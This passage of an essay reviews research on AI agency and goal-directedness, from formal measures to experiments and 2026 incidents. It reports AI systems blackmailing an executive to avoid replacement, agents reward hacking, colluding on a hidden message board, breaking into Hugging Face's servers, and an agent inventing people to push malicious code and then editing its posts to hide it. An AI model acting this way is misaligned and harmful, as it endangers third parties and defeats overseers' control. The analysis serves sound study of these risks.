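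*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) distinguishes executing a policy from generating one. Its example of execution is a Kubernetes operator, a program that keeps a group of computers in a specified state by applying corrective steps a developer wrote in advance. A system that receives a goal in ordinary language may instead work out a course of action that nobody wrote down. In that case the frozen weights generate the plans, so knowing that the weights are frozen is not enough to tell whether the plans would change if the tools worked differently.

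### A score for goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) criticises Kenton and colleagues' procedure because it depends on labelling some variables as "mechanisms", such as the rule that determines where the cheese is. Without these labels, the same causal model may no longer count as containing an agent. The paper also replaces the yes-or-no answer with a measure of how much better a goal predicts a system's choices than random guessing does.

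For a single decision, they start with a model of how a system would choose if it were pursuing the goal:

π_β(d | s) = exp(β · E[U | d, s]) / Σ exp(β · E[U | d′, s])

Here s is the situation, d is one option, and the sum runs over all the options d′. U is the utility, a number for how well an outcome satisfies the goal, and E[U | d, s] is its expected value if the system chooses d in situation s. β controls how reliably the system picks better options. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and when β is large it almost always picks the best one. The same formula turns a language model's scores into probabilities, with 1/T in place of β.

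The goal-directedness of the observed policy π is then

MEG(π) = max over β of E[log π_β(d | s) − log(1/n)]

MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness, n is the number of options, and E is the average over the choices the system actually makes. For several decisions, the score is the sum over all of them, and the model of each choice also accounts for later choices.

Suppose a mouse moves towards some cheese 80% of the time, and the utility is +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The best-fitting β is log 2, which predicts this 80% rate. The average log probability of the mouse's choices is then 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2, or about −0.50. Random guessing gives log ½, or about −0.69. The score is the difference, about 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores about 0.69, the maximum for two options, and one that moves at random scores 0.

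Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score, and the score is always zero for an outcome the system can't affect. But a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because you can predict its behaviour just as well from where the cheese is. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such cases a negative score.

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on a small grid with a cliff along one edge and a wind that sometimes blew the system towards it. The best policy scored 37.8 when the target was a single square, 16.8 when it covered three squares, and 18.9 when it covered four. More policies reach an easy target, so reaching it is weaker evidence of aiming for it. When they searched instead for whichever utility function best predicted the behaviour, the score stayed between about 32 and 35, because the policy kept heading for the nearest part of the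 target. The goal that best describes a system may therefore be narrower than the one its designers set.

The measure covers only situations that arose, so two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves take them to different parts of the grid. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions like Kenton's might help separate real goals from ones that predict behavior well by coincidence, but they leave this to future work.

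Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, instead look at a machine's internal states. They ask whether an observer can consistently interpret those states as beliefs about a hidden situation in which the machine is solving a decision problem. Unlike Kenton and colleagues, they ignore how the machine came to exist. Their definition is a poor guide to what a system can do to others, because even a machine with no outputs can be consistently interpreted as influencing its surroundings.

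### How the answer depends on the frame

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that any measurement of agency depends on choices the observer has already made. The argument is philosophical, and the paper leaves a mathematical definition of a frame for later work. The paper splits the definition of agency by Barandiaran and colleagues (2009) into four conditions and argues that each requires such a choice. The right-hand column of the table applies this point to a coding system.

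| The observer has to choose | Abel and colleagues' example | For a coding system |
|---|---|---|
| Where the system ends | Is a stick part of the person who wields it? | Does it include the harness, tools and notes? |
| What counts as the source of an action | A falling wall gets its energy from the wrecking ball, but a bird flaps its own wings | Did the user's request cause the tool call, or the model's previous output? |
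| What counts as a goal | A broken thermostat that always sets 20°C could have the goal of setting 20°C | Is the goal to repair the program or to pass the tests? |
| What counts as adapting | A fixed policy gives different outputs for different inputs, but always the same output for the same input | Is a new response to an error message enough, or must the weights change? |

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on which variables they include in a model. They show this with a learning program in which one part, the actor, chooses actions using the output of another part, the critic. A detailed model of the program contains two agents, while a coarser but equally accurate model contains one.

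Abel and colleagues go further and call these choices arbitrary, which seems too strong. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but anyone who wants to know whether a train will stop before the end of the line has to measure its speed relative to the track rather than to a passenger on board. The purpose of the question can settle the choice of frame, as it can with levels of abstraction. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that predictive power might help to select a frame. Once an observer has chosen one, the result depends on the facts, such as whether the mouse changes direction when the cheese moves.

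### Applying the tests to language models

The amount of computation these tests require is a major obstacle. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible replies of 100 tokens, and a device rule has to cover every prompt as well. Orseau and colleagues' most general version considers every rule a computer could follow, which no real computer could do, so they also discuss versions that penalise rules that take a long time to run. MacDermott and colleagues' method requires running different policies in the system's environment, and they warn that it may be intractable for large problems.

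They also point out that scoring a language model on the text it produces would tell us little. If any utility function is allowed, one can always say that the model's goal was to write exactly what it wrote, and a model without randomness would then get the maximum score. A more useful test would measure an effect of that text, such as whether a program runs after a coding system repairs it.

The tester also has to decide whether to examine the model or the deployed system. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026), a roadmap for self-improving AI agents, separates them in its notation. If y is the text the model generates and ξ is the part of the harness that extracts a command from it, the action is

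a = ξ(y)

Only the action a reaches the outside world, while the text y may also contain reasoning. If a model keeps writing sensible plans to find a file, but makes formatting mistakes that stop the parser from extracting any command, only the text is evidence of a goal. If the harness automatically repeats every failed command, the deployed system may look persistent even though the model contributed little to that. A result for the model therefore doesn't automatically apply to the deployed system, or vice versa.

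A system can also fail because it lacks an ability rather than the goal. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt et al., 2025) therefore compares a model's performance with what it could have achieved by fully using its abilities. On the paper's scale, 1 means full use and 0 means performance no better than random. A model that measures blocks poorly won't build the best possible tower, but it can still score 1 by building the best tower that its measuring ability allows.

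*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) comes closer to the example of the walker. Its experiments place a language-model agent in a grid world, vary the grid's size and the number of obstacles, and then alter the environment to see whether the agent still heads for its goal. They also use probes to look for information about the goal inside the network.

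Both studies start from a task that researchers chose. This makes the tests practical, but the tests can miss a goal nobody thought of. MacDermott and colleagues similarly warn that a system may score low on their own measure only because nobody measured the outcome it was pursuing.

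## Experiments on goals, beliefs and unprompted behaviour

Some experimenters give a model a goal and measure how well the model pursues it. Others look for preferences that nobody assigned, leave a model running without a task, or threaten to replace it. Most of these experiments used models from 2024 and 2025, which developers have since replaced, so the exact numbers are a poor guide to current systems.

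### Do models use the abilities they have?

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* scores how fully a model uses its abilities for a goal in its prompt:

GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

R is the model's average result, R₀ is the result of acting at random, and R* is the result the model would get if it fully used its abilities. In one task, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of the available blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, so two random ones make a tower of 15 cm on average. If a model's abilities would allow an average of 16.8 cm and it reaches 16.2 cm, it scores (16.2 − 15)/(16.8 − 15), or about 0.67.

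To estimate R*, the researchers tested the parts of a task separately. They first asked each model only to find the height of one block. A model could measure a block any number of times, but each reading had a random error of about 10%. Averaging four readings halves the error. The researchers recorded each model's mistakes, then simulated how tall a tower would be if its builder made the same mistakes. In a harder task, the model had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height and build them. During this task, the software replaced about one action in five with a random one and sometimes inserted a passage from Wikipedia as a distraction.

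In March and April 2025 the researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Most did not fully use their abilities, although none of the main tasks involved more than five blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to doing so. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. In one run Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more readings, but built a poor tower without taking them.

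Models often do worse as their prompts get longer, which might explain the drop. To check, the researchers led the Gemini models through the same steps one at a time in a single long conversation. The models generally did better than when they had to organise the task themselves, so length isn't the whole explanation. Training is a more serious confound. If developers trained a model to give short answers and finish quickly, a model that stops measuring early may be pursuing that goal successfully. The researchers acknowledge that they measured only how well models pursue the goal in the prompt.

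Some people argue that a model's goals come from outside it. The goal in this study did, but the prompt alone did not determine how hard the model worked towards it. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all the main tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is partly a property of the model. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it fell well short of what it could do.

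A high score isn't necessarily good for safety, since a system that will do anything for its goal is more dangerous than one that sometimes stops. The researchers also tried reasoning models, but left them out because they often made up the environment's replies. Developers now commonly use reasoning models in agent loops, so researchers would need to repeat the experiment before applying its results to current systems.

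### Do beliefs guide what a model does?

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) looked for beliefs inside two open models, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. They took their question from a list of possible indicators of consciousness but do not claim to have tested for consciousness.

Their prompts create a conflict between two answers. For example, a prompt might say that according to the BBC the capital of France is New York, and then ask for the capital of France. While the model reasons, the researchers copy its internal activity at one point. They insert the copy into a separate run of the same model, in place of the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the second run writes about Paris, they count Paris as present at that point. Repeating this at many points gives each answer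 a score between 0 and 1. They subtract the false answer's score from the true answer's, so a positive difference means the true answer is dominant.

| What the prompt contains | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| The false answer, mentioned in a neutral sentence | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| The false answer, credited to an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| The false answer, credited to an encyclopedia | −0.40 | 0.20 |

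The model shifted further toward the false answer when the prompt asserted it than when the prompt only mentioned it, and slightly further still when the source was respectable. Testimony affects people's beliefs in roughly the same way.

To test whether these states affect the answer, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues took internal activity that encoded the answer the model had not chosen and added it to later steps of the reasoning. This shifted the model towards that answer in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases, depending on the model and task, compared with 50% by chance. They counted any shift in that direction, however small. If Paris's lead over New York fell from 4 points to 3, for example, that counted, although the model would still answer "Paris". The states therefore influence what the model answers, but these percentages don't measure how often its answer changed.

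The same study tested whether models can monitor these states. The researchers showed a model 30 questions labelled 1, 2 or 3 according to how strongly one of the answers had dominated its activity. They then asked it to label new questions, without explaining what the labels meant. Gemma was right on 39% to 48% of them, compared with 33% for guessing. Llama was right on 46% to 54% of factual questions, but only 34% to 35% of sentences with an ambiguous pronoun.

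A model could beat chance by using clues in the questions' wording. The researchers therefore kept the text the same and injected activity that encoded the false answer. On factual questions, Gemma then gave that answer the "high" label 47% of the time, up from 17%. This is better evidence of self-monitoring than the accuracy figures, though the injection had no effect on Llama in the pronoun task.

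The main weakness is how Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues define belief. They count a concept as a belief if it emerges in the model's internal activity in response to the input. But someone who considers whether New York is the capital of France and rejects the idea doesn't believe it. Averaging over all of the reasoning reduces this problem, because a passing thought counts for little. Even so, the score may measure how prominent an answer is in the model's reasoning more than whether the model accepts it.

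A language model is a fixed mathematical function, but that description leaves out the states between the prompt and the answer. In this experiment, changing those states changed the output while the prompt stayed the same. Block's conversation machine has no such states, because it goes straight from the conversation so far to a stored reply.

### Preferences that nobody assigned

The block-building study could detect only the goal given in the prompt. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for preferences that no prompt had supplied. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked them to choose one, answering only "A" or "B". They asked each question in both orders to cancel out any tendency to choose the first option.

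They tested whether a single scale of value could explain the choices. In their model, each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and some random variation σ²(x), and the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which turns any number into a probability. If x is 1 point better than y and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

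The larger the model, the better this formula predicted its choices. A model has no consistent ranking if it prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Choosing at random would produce such a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

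No developer would have wanted some of these preferences. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Larger models were more averse to futures in which their own preferences had changed, though Mazeika and colleagues say this doesn't show that current models actively resist such changes. They conclude that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense".

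One objection is that the format of the questions may have produced the ranking. Someone who values all lives equally but has to choose between two countries every time might pick whichever comes first in the alphabet. Her choices would be perfectly consistent, and a formula could predict all of them, but they would not reflect her values. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that the main findings of *Utility Engineering* do not replicate when a model can say that it is indifferent.

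Khan and colleagues also gave five leading models survey questions about social and political attitudes. They reversed the order of the possible answers, or asked for an answer's number instead of its words. These changes often moved a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries in surveys of people. Mazeika and colleagues asked their questions in both orders, which deals with the effect of order but not with the missing option.

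Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, found a different kind of inconsistency when they asked models to estimate what a person would pay for things. Someone who would pay $10 for a mug and $25 for a lamp should be willing to pay $15 to exchange the mug for the lamp. The models' estimates departed from this pattern too much for a single utility function to summarise them. This is only indirect evidence about a model's own preferences, since the questions were about somebody else's.

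The coherence does replicate on newer models when they are forced to choose. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the procedure with seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, on outcomes involving religions, countries, animals and policies. The fitted rankings predicted 94.4% of the choices held out for testing. Zhou and Ackerman then asked whether a model would work harder for an outcome it ranked highly.

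Zhou and Ackerman told each model that it was competing to produce the best essay, grant proposal, report on a technical failure or translation, and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work won. One version of the prompt named an outcome the model had ranked high, and another named one it had ranked low. Three other language models, which were not told the outcome, then judged which piece of work was better. The researchers tested other changes to the prompt in the same way.

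| First version compared with second | How often judges preferred the first |
|---|---|
| Urged to do well, or not urged | 76.8% |
| Described as "world-class", or as "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Working for a high-ranked outcome, or a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| Working for a harmful outcome, or for none | 40.5% |

The third figure is indistinguishable from 50%, so even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives did not lead to better work than having nothing at stake. The other rows show that the models could write better or worse and that the judges could tell, which rules out some simple explanations for this result. The models did not simply ignore the sponsor's promises, since a similar promise with harmful outcomes made their work worse, but they may still not have treated the promise to save lives as real. Developers train models not to help with harm, which may explain why only the harmful outcomes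 had an effect.

Like the block-building study, these experiments bear on the claim that a model's goals come from outside. Mazeika and colleagues found preferences that nobody had assigned, so a model can acquire a consistent pattern of choice that its developers did not intend. But calling that pattern a goal requires evidence that the model acts to bring about the outcomes it prefers. Zhou and Ackerman found none, which weakens the suggestion that the rankings are hidden goals. They did not test the most advanced models, though, and a model writing an essay can do little to pursue an outcome except write well. Their result would not apply to a system that could act on its preferences directly, for example by approving one payment and refusing another.

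### A loop with no task

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, tested what language models do when their input contains no task. The study ran six models (Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, o3, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) in an agent loop. After each cycle, the software restarted the model with its earlier text and a closing note it had written to itself. The model could store memories and send messages to a human operator, who normally wrote only in reply, but it had no other way to affect anything. Each model had three runs of ten cycles.

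Szeider sorts the 18 runs into three patterns. In seven runs, the model set itself a project and carried it out. In four, it designed experiments on itself. For example, Gemini wrongly predicted its first action in the next cycle. In the other seven, it wrote philosophy about its own nature.

In one of the projects, an o3 run moved far from its prompt. It began by reviewing what it already knew about how ants find routes by laying chemical trails, though nobody had mentioned ants. It proposed adding a repellent trail to algorithms that imitate ants, worked out some of the mathematics, and wrote a program to test the idea. It couldn't run the program, so in the last cycle it went through the code step by step and identified four bugs.

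The prompt, however, described the model as an agent "designed for continuous exploration", told it that it could do what it wanted, and said it must choose for itself what to explore. A model that then explores something is following instructions. The operator's replies also had some influence. In one run, the operator told Gemini that the purpose was to see what emerges when an agent is free to investigate whatever interests it, and the model went on to study emergence. A better comparison would include a prompt that doesn't mention exploration, and one that says the model may do nothing.

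Still, the six models responded differently to the same prompt. All the GPT-5 and o3 runs produced projects, and all the Opus runs produced philosophy. If each run had fallen into one of the three patterns at random, the chance that at least three of the six models would show the same pattern in all their runs would be about 2%. That figure makes the result look stronger than it is, because Szeider defined the patterns after seeing the runs. The consistency might also partly reflect settings that allowed little randomness, although Grok showed all three patterns with its temperature at zero.

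The experiment is most relevant to the claims that a model never starts by itself and that nothing persists between calls. Both claims are still true of the model itself, but not of the deployed system, because its software started every cycle and stored the memories.

The claim that goals come from outside is harder to assess. The prompt gave the models a general purpose, to explore, but not a topic. Since the models shared a prompt, the differences between them probably come mostly from their training. Szeider thinks training on human writing is the most plausible explanation. Training could also be counted as outside the model, but only in the sense that upbringing is outside a person.

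There were no requests from the models for more abilities and no attempts to keep running beyond their sessions. This is mildly reassuring, but the models had hardly any means of doing harm, faced no threats, and ran for only ten cycles.

### Blackmail at a fictional company

In an Anthropic experiment, something did threaten the model. *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025) gave 16 models from several developers control of email accounts at fictional companies. In the best-known scenario, the model works for a company called Summit Bridge, and its instructions give it a goal, such as advancing American industrial competitiveness. It learns from emails that the company's new direction conflicts with that goal, that an executive plans to replace it that afternoon, and that the executive is having an affair. Nobody tells the model to use the affair.

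Many of the models threatened to expose him unless he cancelled the replacement. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

To find what caused the blackmail, the researchers removed parts of the scenario. No model blackmailed anyone when there was neither a threat of replacement nor a conflict of goals. When the model faced replacement by one that would pursue the same goal, many models still used blackmail. The researchers tested a conflict of goals without a threat in a second scenario, where a model could leak confidential documents to another company that shared its goal, and some models did.

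These results partly fit Hinton's prediction that an agent will derive a goal of survival from whatever goal people give it. The prediction fits less well in runs where the replacement would pursue the same goal, because that goal could succeed without the original model. In those runs, the model may have had some tendency to preserve itself for its own sake, or it may have continued the story the way stories about threatened machines usually go.

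The second possibility is that the models were role-playing, since the scenario resembles the plot of a thriller, with a villain, a secret and a deadline. Lynch and colleagues raise a similar worry. They placed the important facts close together, which may have led the models to treat every fact as meant to be used, and they left few alternatives to blackmail. They also said they knew of no such behaviour in real deployments at the time.

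The researchers tried to test whether the models took the scenario seriously by asking Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being evaluated. If the blackmail were only a performance for the experimenters, it should have been more common when the model wrote that it was being evaluated. But the researchers did not control what the model concluded, so the two groups of runs may have differed in other ways. Writing that the situation was real could also have been part of a role-play, since a character in a story normally treats the story as real.

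The study bears on two claims in the input-output argument. People gave the models their main goal but did not tell them to pursue it through blackmail. The models' text was also an action, because the software sent it as an email. The role-play objection gives good reason to doubt that the models wanted to survive, but little reason to think they would be safe with a real email account. Shanahan and colleagues accept that a system that is only playing a part can still do serious harm.

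The percentages describe particular models from the first half of 2025 in a scenario that researchers designed to provoke bad behaviour. They do not predict how often newer models, or any model in an ordinary office, would behave this way.

### Whose goal it is, and whether the behaviour carries over

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes describing a system "as if" it had goals from claiming that it has intentions. The experiments support the first kind of description to varying degrees. They can't establish that a system has intentions, because people who disagree about what makes a goal one's own would interpret the same results differently.

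Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil might see the beginnings of what they require in the o3 run about ants, since the system formed new aims from its stored history. Barandiaran and Almendros would answer that nothing was at stake for the system, and Keshet that it had not committed itself to anything. Another hundred cycles would strengthen the case under the first theory but make no difference under the other two. Self-reports don't settle the matter either. When Szeider had the six models rate the inner experience of the systems behind the 18 runs from 1 to 10, the same record could receive a 1 from one model and a 9 from another.

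Evidence can show whether behaviour in staged tests carries over to ordinary use, but some of it must come from outside those tests. A contrived scenario may exaggerate a tendency by leaving a dramatic act as the only way out, or it may hide a tendency. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* warns that success at a task becomes weaker evidence of good aims as systems become more capable, because a system with bad aims may have reason to behave well. Good behaviour in a test is even weaker evidence if the system can also tell that it is being tested.

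More realistic scenarios would reduce both problems, and so would examining the network's internal activity, as Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues did. But to measure the size and direction of the remaining error, researchers have to compare their tests with records of what the same systems did in real use.

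## The 2026 incidents and the dispute over "going rogue"

Two incidents in July 2026 fall between a staged experiment and ordinary use. In both, AI agents were taking a test of their hacking skills, but some acted against real organisations outside the test. Many journalists wrote that the AI had "gone rogue". Commentators disagree about whether the agents had goals of their own, pursued their assigned goals too zealously, or behaved as anyone should expect of badly supervised software.

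### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In early July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit weaknesses in software. Here "agent" means one copy of a model in an agent loop with its own task, which leaves open whether the model has agency in the disputed sense. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in worked. Under its instructions, using any other method counted as failure. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 explains that the company had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

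Two employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that many agents had impossible tasks, because nobody could exploit the target through the specified weakness. ExploitGym's makers did not intend this, but estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets cannot be exploited as specified. Agents with such tasks began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 shared an improvised message board, where they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which ran from 11 to 13 July. According to OpenAI, agents ran code on Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.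 About 95% of the attackers used an internal research model that OpenAI says it never meant to release, and the rest used the public model GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn about a check they expected on their work. Fortune (2026) had reported in July that they went there for the answers, but within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce correct flags without breaking into their targets. They had also read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and concluded from it that a scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify any flag they had got in the wrong way. OpenAI had set up no such check, so the flags would have passed.

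METR used AI agents to classify the reasons 100 of the attackers gave in their written reasoning as they joined. An attacker could give several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Attackers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Another agent's assignment, or a division of labour | 25 |
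| Helping other agents | 21 |

Understanding the scorer was the main reason for roughly 60 of the 100, and finding solutions or other agents' records for about 30, so the July account was partly right. METR had no time to check these classifications closely.

Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task. One noted this and continued anyway: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR documents one agent that concluded the activity was malicious and declined to take part. Another kept using stolen login details but avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines. In a third case, an agent asked the board whether it could email a researcher to request access to a dataset, then dropped the idea when another agent objected that this would be manipulation. No agent alerted a human, and METR's search of all the transcripts found only three to six that considered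 it.

### Ten runs out of 122

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a smaller incident later that month, while testing seven models on a hacking challenge in a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, and the developers' filters against misuse were off. AISI's *Incident Report* records 122 runs in total. In 10 of them, or about 8%, an agent took unsanctioned action on the real internet. The split between models in the table follows from AISI's totals.

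| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

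Mythos 5 acted this way in about a fifth of its runs, but the runs were not independent. Most of the 19 actions came from one long line of activity, and an agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, so a second test could easily produce a very different percentage.

Higgins explained a later OpenAI incident by saying that nobody had forbidden what the agents did. This fits the AISI runs fairly well. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because that hadn't seemed necessary with models trained to behave well. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude that it could succeed only by going beyond its task, although agents in other runs acted the same way when they had what they needed. The explanation fits the Hugging Face attack poorly, because ExploitGym's instructions ruled out every method but one.

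### Did the agents have the wrong goals?

The most alarming interpretation of the attack is that AI systems can acquire goals their makers did not intend, and that more capable systems with such goals could be catastrophic. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic over such fears, described the attack as part of the models' general strategy to understand how they would be graded. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the agents' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks" but makes no such forecast.

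Getting a passing score is the goal that best predicts what the agents did. Their assigned goal was narrower, to break into the target in the specified way. An agent with an impossible task could not do that, but it might still get a passing score. Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for scoring well in a way the task's designer did not intend, and OpenAI's technical report treats it as a common problem in training and testing.

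The agents' behaviour also changed when the route to a passing score changed, which is the sign of goal-directedness used in the formal tests. They had been working on several ways to deceive the scorer. When one agent found a way to get data out of Hugging Face, hundreds switched to that attack. Activity there fell when the attack produced nothing useful about scoring, but many agents' runs also ended at about that time, which could also explain the fall.

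The evidence for the survival goal that Hinton predicted is much weaker. Some agents on the board volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own runs but might help the others. One wrote that its prospects were "maybe already near zero" and that sacrifice was therefore "rational". Hinton could reply that an agent with an impossible task has little reason to survive. Survival would then be a means that an agent can give up, which is less worrying than a fixed drive.

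So the attack supports the worry that agents trained to score well will go to great lengths for a score, even doing things they describe as wrong. Forecasts of extinction depend on many further steps. The Los Angeles Times quotes Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND, who calls such forecasts "prophecies" because they depend on assumptions nobody can test.

### Obedience and the capacity to refuse

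Fernández-Macías, writing for Social Europe, argues that the incident shows the agents had no agency. He defines agency as the capacity to originate one's own goals, and his test is whether a system can refuse a task because of its own values or interests. The agents worked for days on absurd tasks, which he argues real agents would have questioned, or they would have broken out to be free. He anticipates the objection that people also follow absurd orders, and replies that people have to overcome their own judgement or discomfort to do so, whereas these systems had nothing to overcome.

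He is right that the agents did nearly everything METR describes to pass the test or to help other agents pass it. But "obedience" is an odd word for this. A student who is told to answer without notes and breaks into the office for the marking scheme has disobeyed the teacher, even though the student did it to get a good mark. The agents obeyed only if their assigned goal was to pass by any means, and that contradicts their instructions.

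The claim that real agents would have tried to be free also assumes that every agent values freedom. A bee that dies defending its hive isn't trying to escape, but it counts as an agent under Barandiaran and Almendros's theory.

As for the agents that gave up their own chances, Fernández-Macías points out that such systems routinely start and stop copies of themselves, and that their developers had trained these models to help each other. An OpenAI researcher told METR something similar about the training, but METR did not investigate this. If this explains the agents' behavior, their tendency to help came from outside, as Fernández-Macías says. But no human had made helping part of the task, and it sometimes led an agent to abandon its assigned task.

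The refusals are the hardest evidence for him to explain, since he made refusal the test. He dismisses them as statistical variation, because copies of the same model refused in some runs and joined in others. Randomness certainly plays a part, as each token depends on a random draw. But the draw might either lead straight to a refusal, whatever the situation, or determine whether the model's text raises the question of harm, in which case the answer might determine what the agent does. Similarly, a tired clerk may or may not notice that a form is fraudulent, and refuses to stamp it only when she does.

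An experiment could tell these apart. Researchers could restart an agent a hundred times from the moment before it refused, then do the same with a message in its prompt saying that Hugging Face had agreed to the attack. Suppose it refused 30 times without the message and twice with it. Chance alone would then explain the refusals poorly, because they would depend on whether the agent had been told that the victim consented. Fernández-Macías could still say that the agent's objection to harming people came from training, but the criterion would then be where a value comes from, and people also get most of their values from others.

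Without that experiment, his test gives no result either way. If every agent had joined the attack, he could have said that they were unable to refuse, and when one declined, he attributed it to chance. He describes those who declined as a minority, but METR documents only one outright refusal and doesn't estimate how many agents declined. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined it, and METR doesn't say that the remaining agents, at most 53, refused. One clear refusal is too little evidence to show whether the agents had a stable capacity to refuse.

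### Could the agents question their plans?

Archer and Suhendra (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, argue that the idea of a rogue AI contradicts itself, because such an AI would have enough general intelligence to overpower people but too little to notice that a command had become absurd. They say a chess engine doesn't consider whether a game is worth winning because it deals only with the board, whereas people can treat repeated failure as a sign that the plan itself is wrong. They call language models "plot extenders", which continue a story from within but can't step back from it, and apply this description to both the attack and the 2025 blackmail study.

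The agents did revise their ideas about the world. When some of their machines restarted unexpectedly, one theory was that the machines lacked memory. That theory lost support when other agents reported restarts that didn't fit it, and one agent built a logging system to decide between other explanations. An agent that had suggested a way to collect information about the scorer later removed its own version because it estimated that the risk to its task outweighed the benefit. But Archer and Suhendra distinguish technical obstacles to a plan from reasons to doubt it, and these agents were dealing with obstacles.

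The response to the impossible tasks fits their argument better. Many agents correctly concluded that they could not succeed as instructed, and they looked for ways to cheat. A sensible employee would have told whoever had set the task.

However, the setting gave them little chance to do anything else. One agent that came across evidence of the break-in considered telling someone, then wrote "No user" and carried on. METR notes that agents that made such remarks didn't look for another way to report the problem, so the setting is only part of the explanation. Training may also contribute. OpenAI calls the main model "highly-persistent" and says in its technical report that persistence is valuable but can make misalignment worse. A model trained to keep trying may fail to stop because of that training, rather than because language models can't question a plan. Giving the same model a simple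 way to report an impossible task would help to show which explanation is right.

Even if Archer and Suhendra are right, they have shown only that such a system lacks a certain kind of intelligence. It can still break into a company, and a system is more dangerous if it can't tell when to stop. Archer and Suhendra accept that the systems pose risks.

### Two stances towards one attack

Salvaggio (2026), in *To Make AI Rules, Policymakers Must Resist the Influence of 'Radical Intentionalists'*, uses Dennett's stances to explain what he thinks is wrong with the debate. He often takes the intentional stance himself, because he finds it useful to ask what a model is trying to do. He objects to people in the industry who take only that stance and say that a model's behaviour no longer follows from its designers' decisions. He argues that this moves accountability from the company to the machine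 and encourages governments to regulate the product instead of the company. He also thinks it is wrong to treat a model as fully predictable or its words as meaningless, since text that runs code is action in the world "whether it has intent or not".

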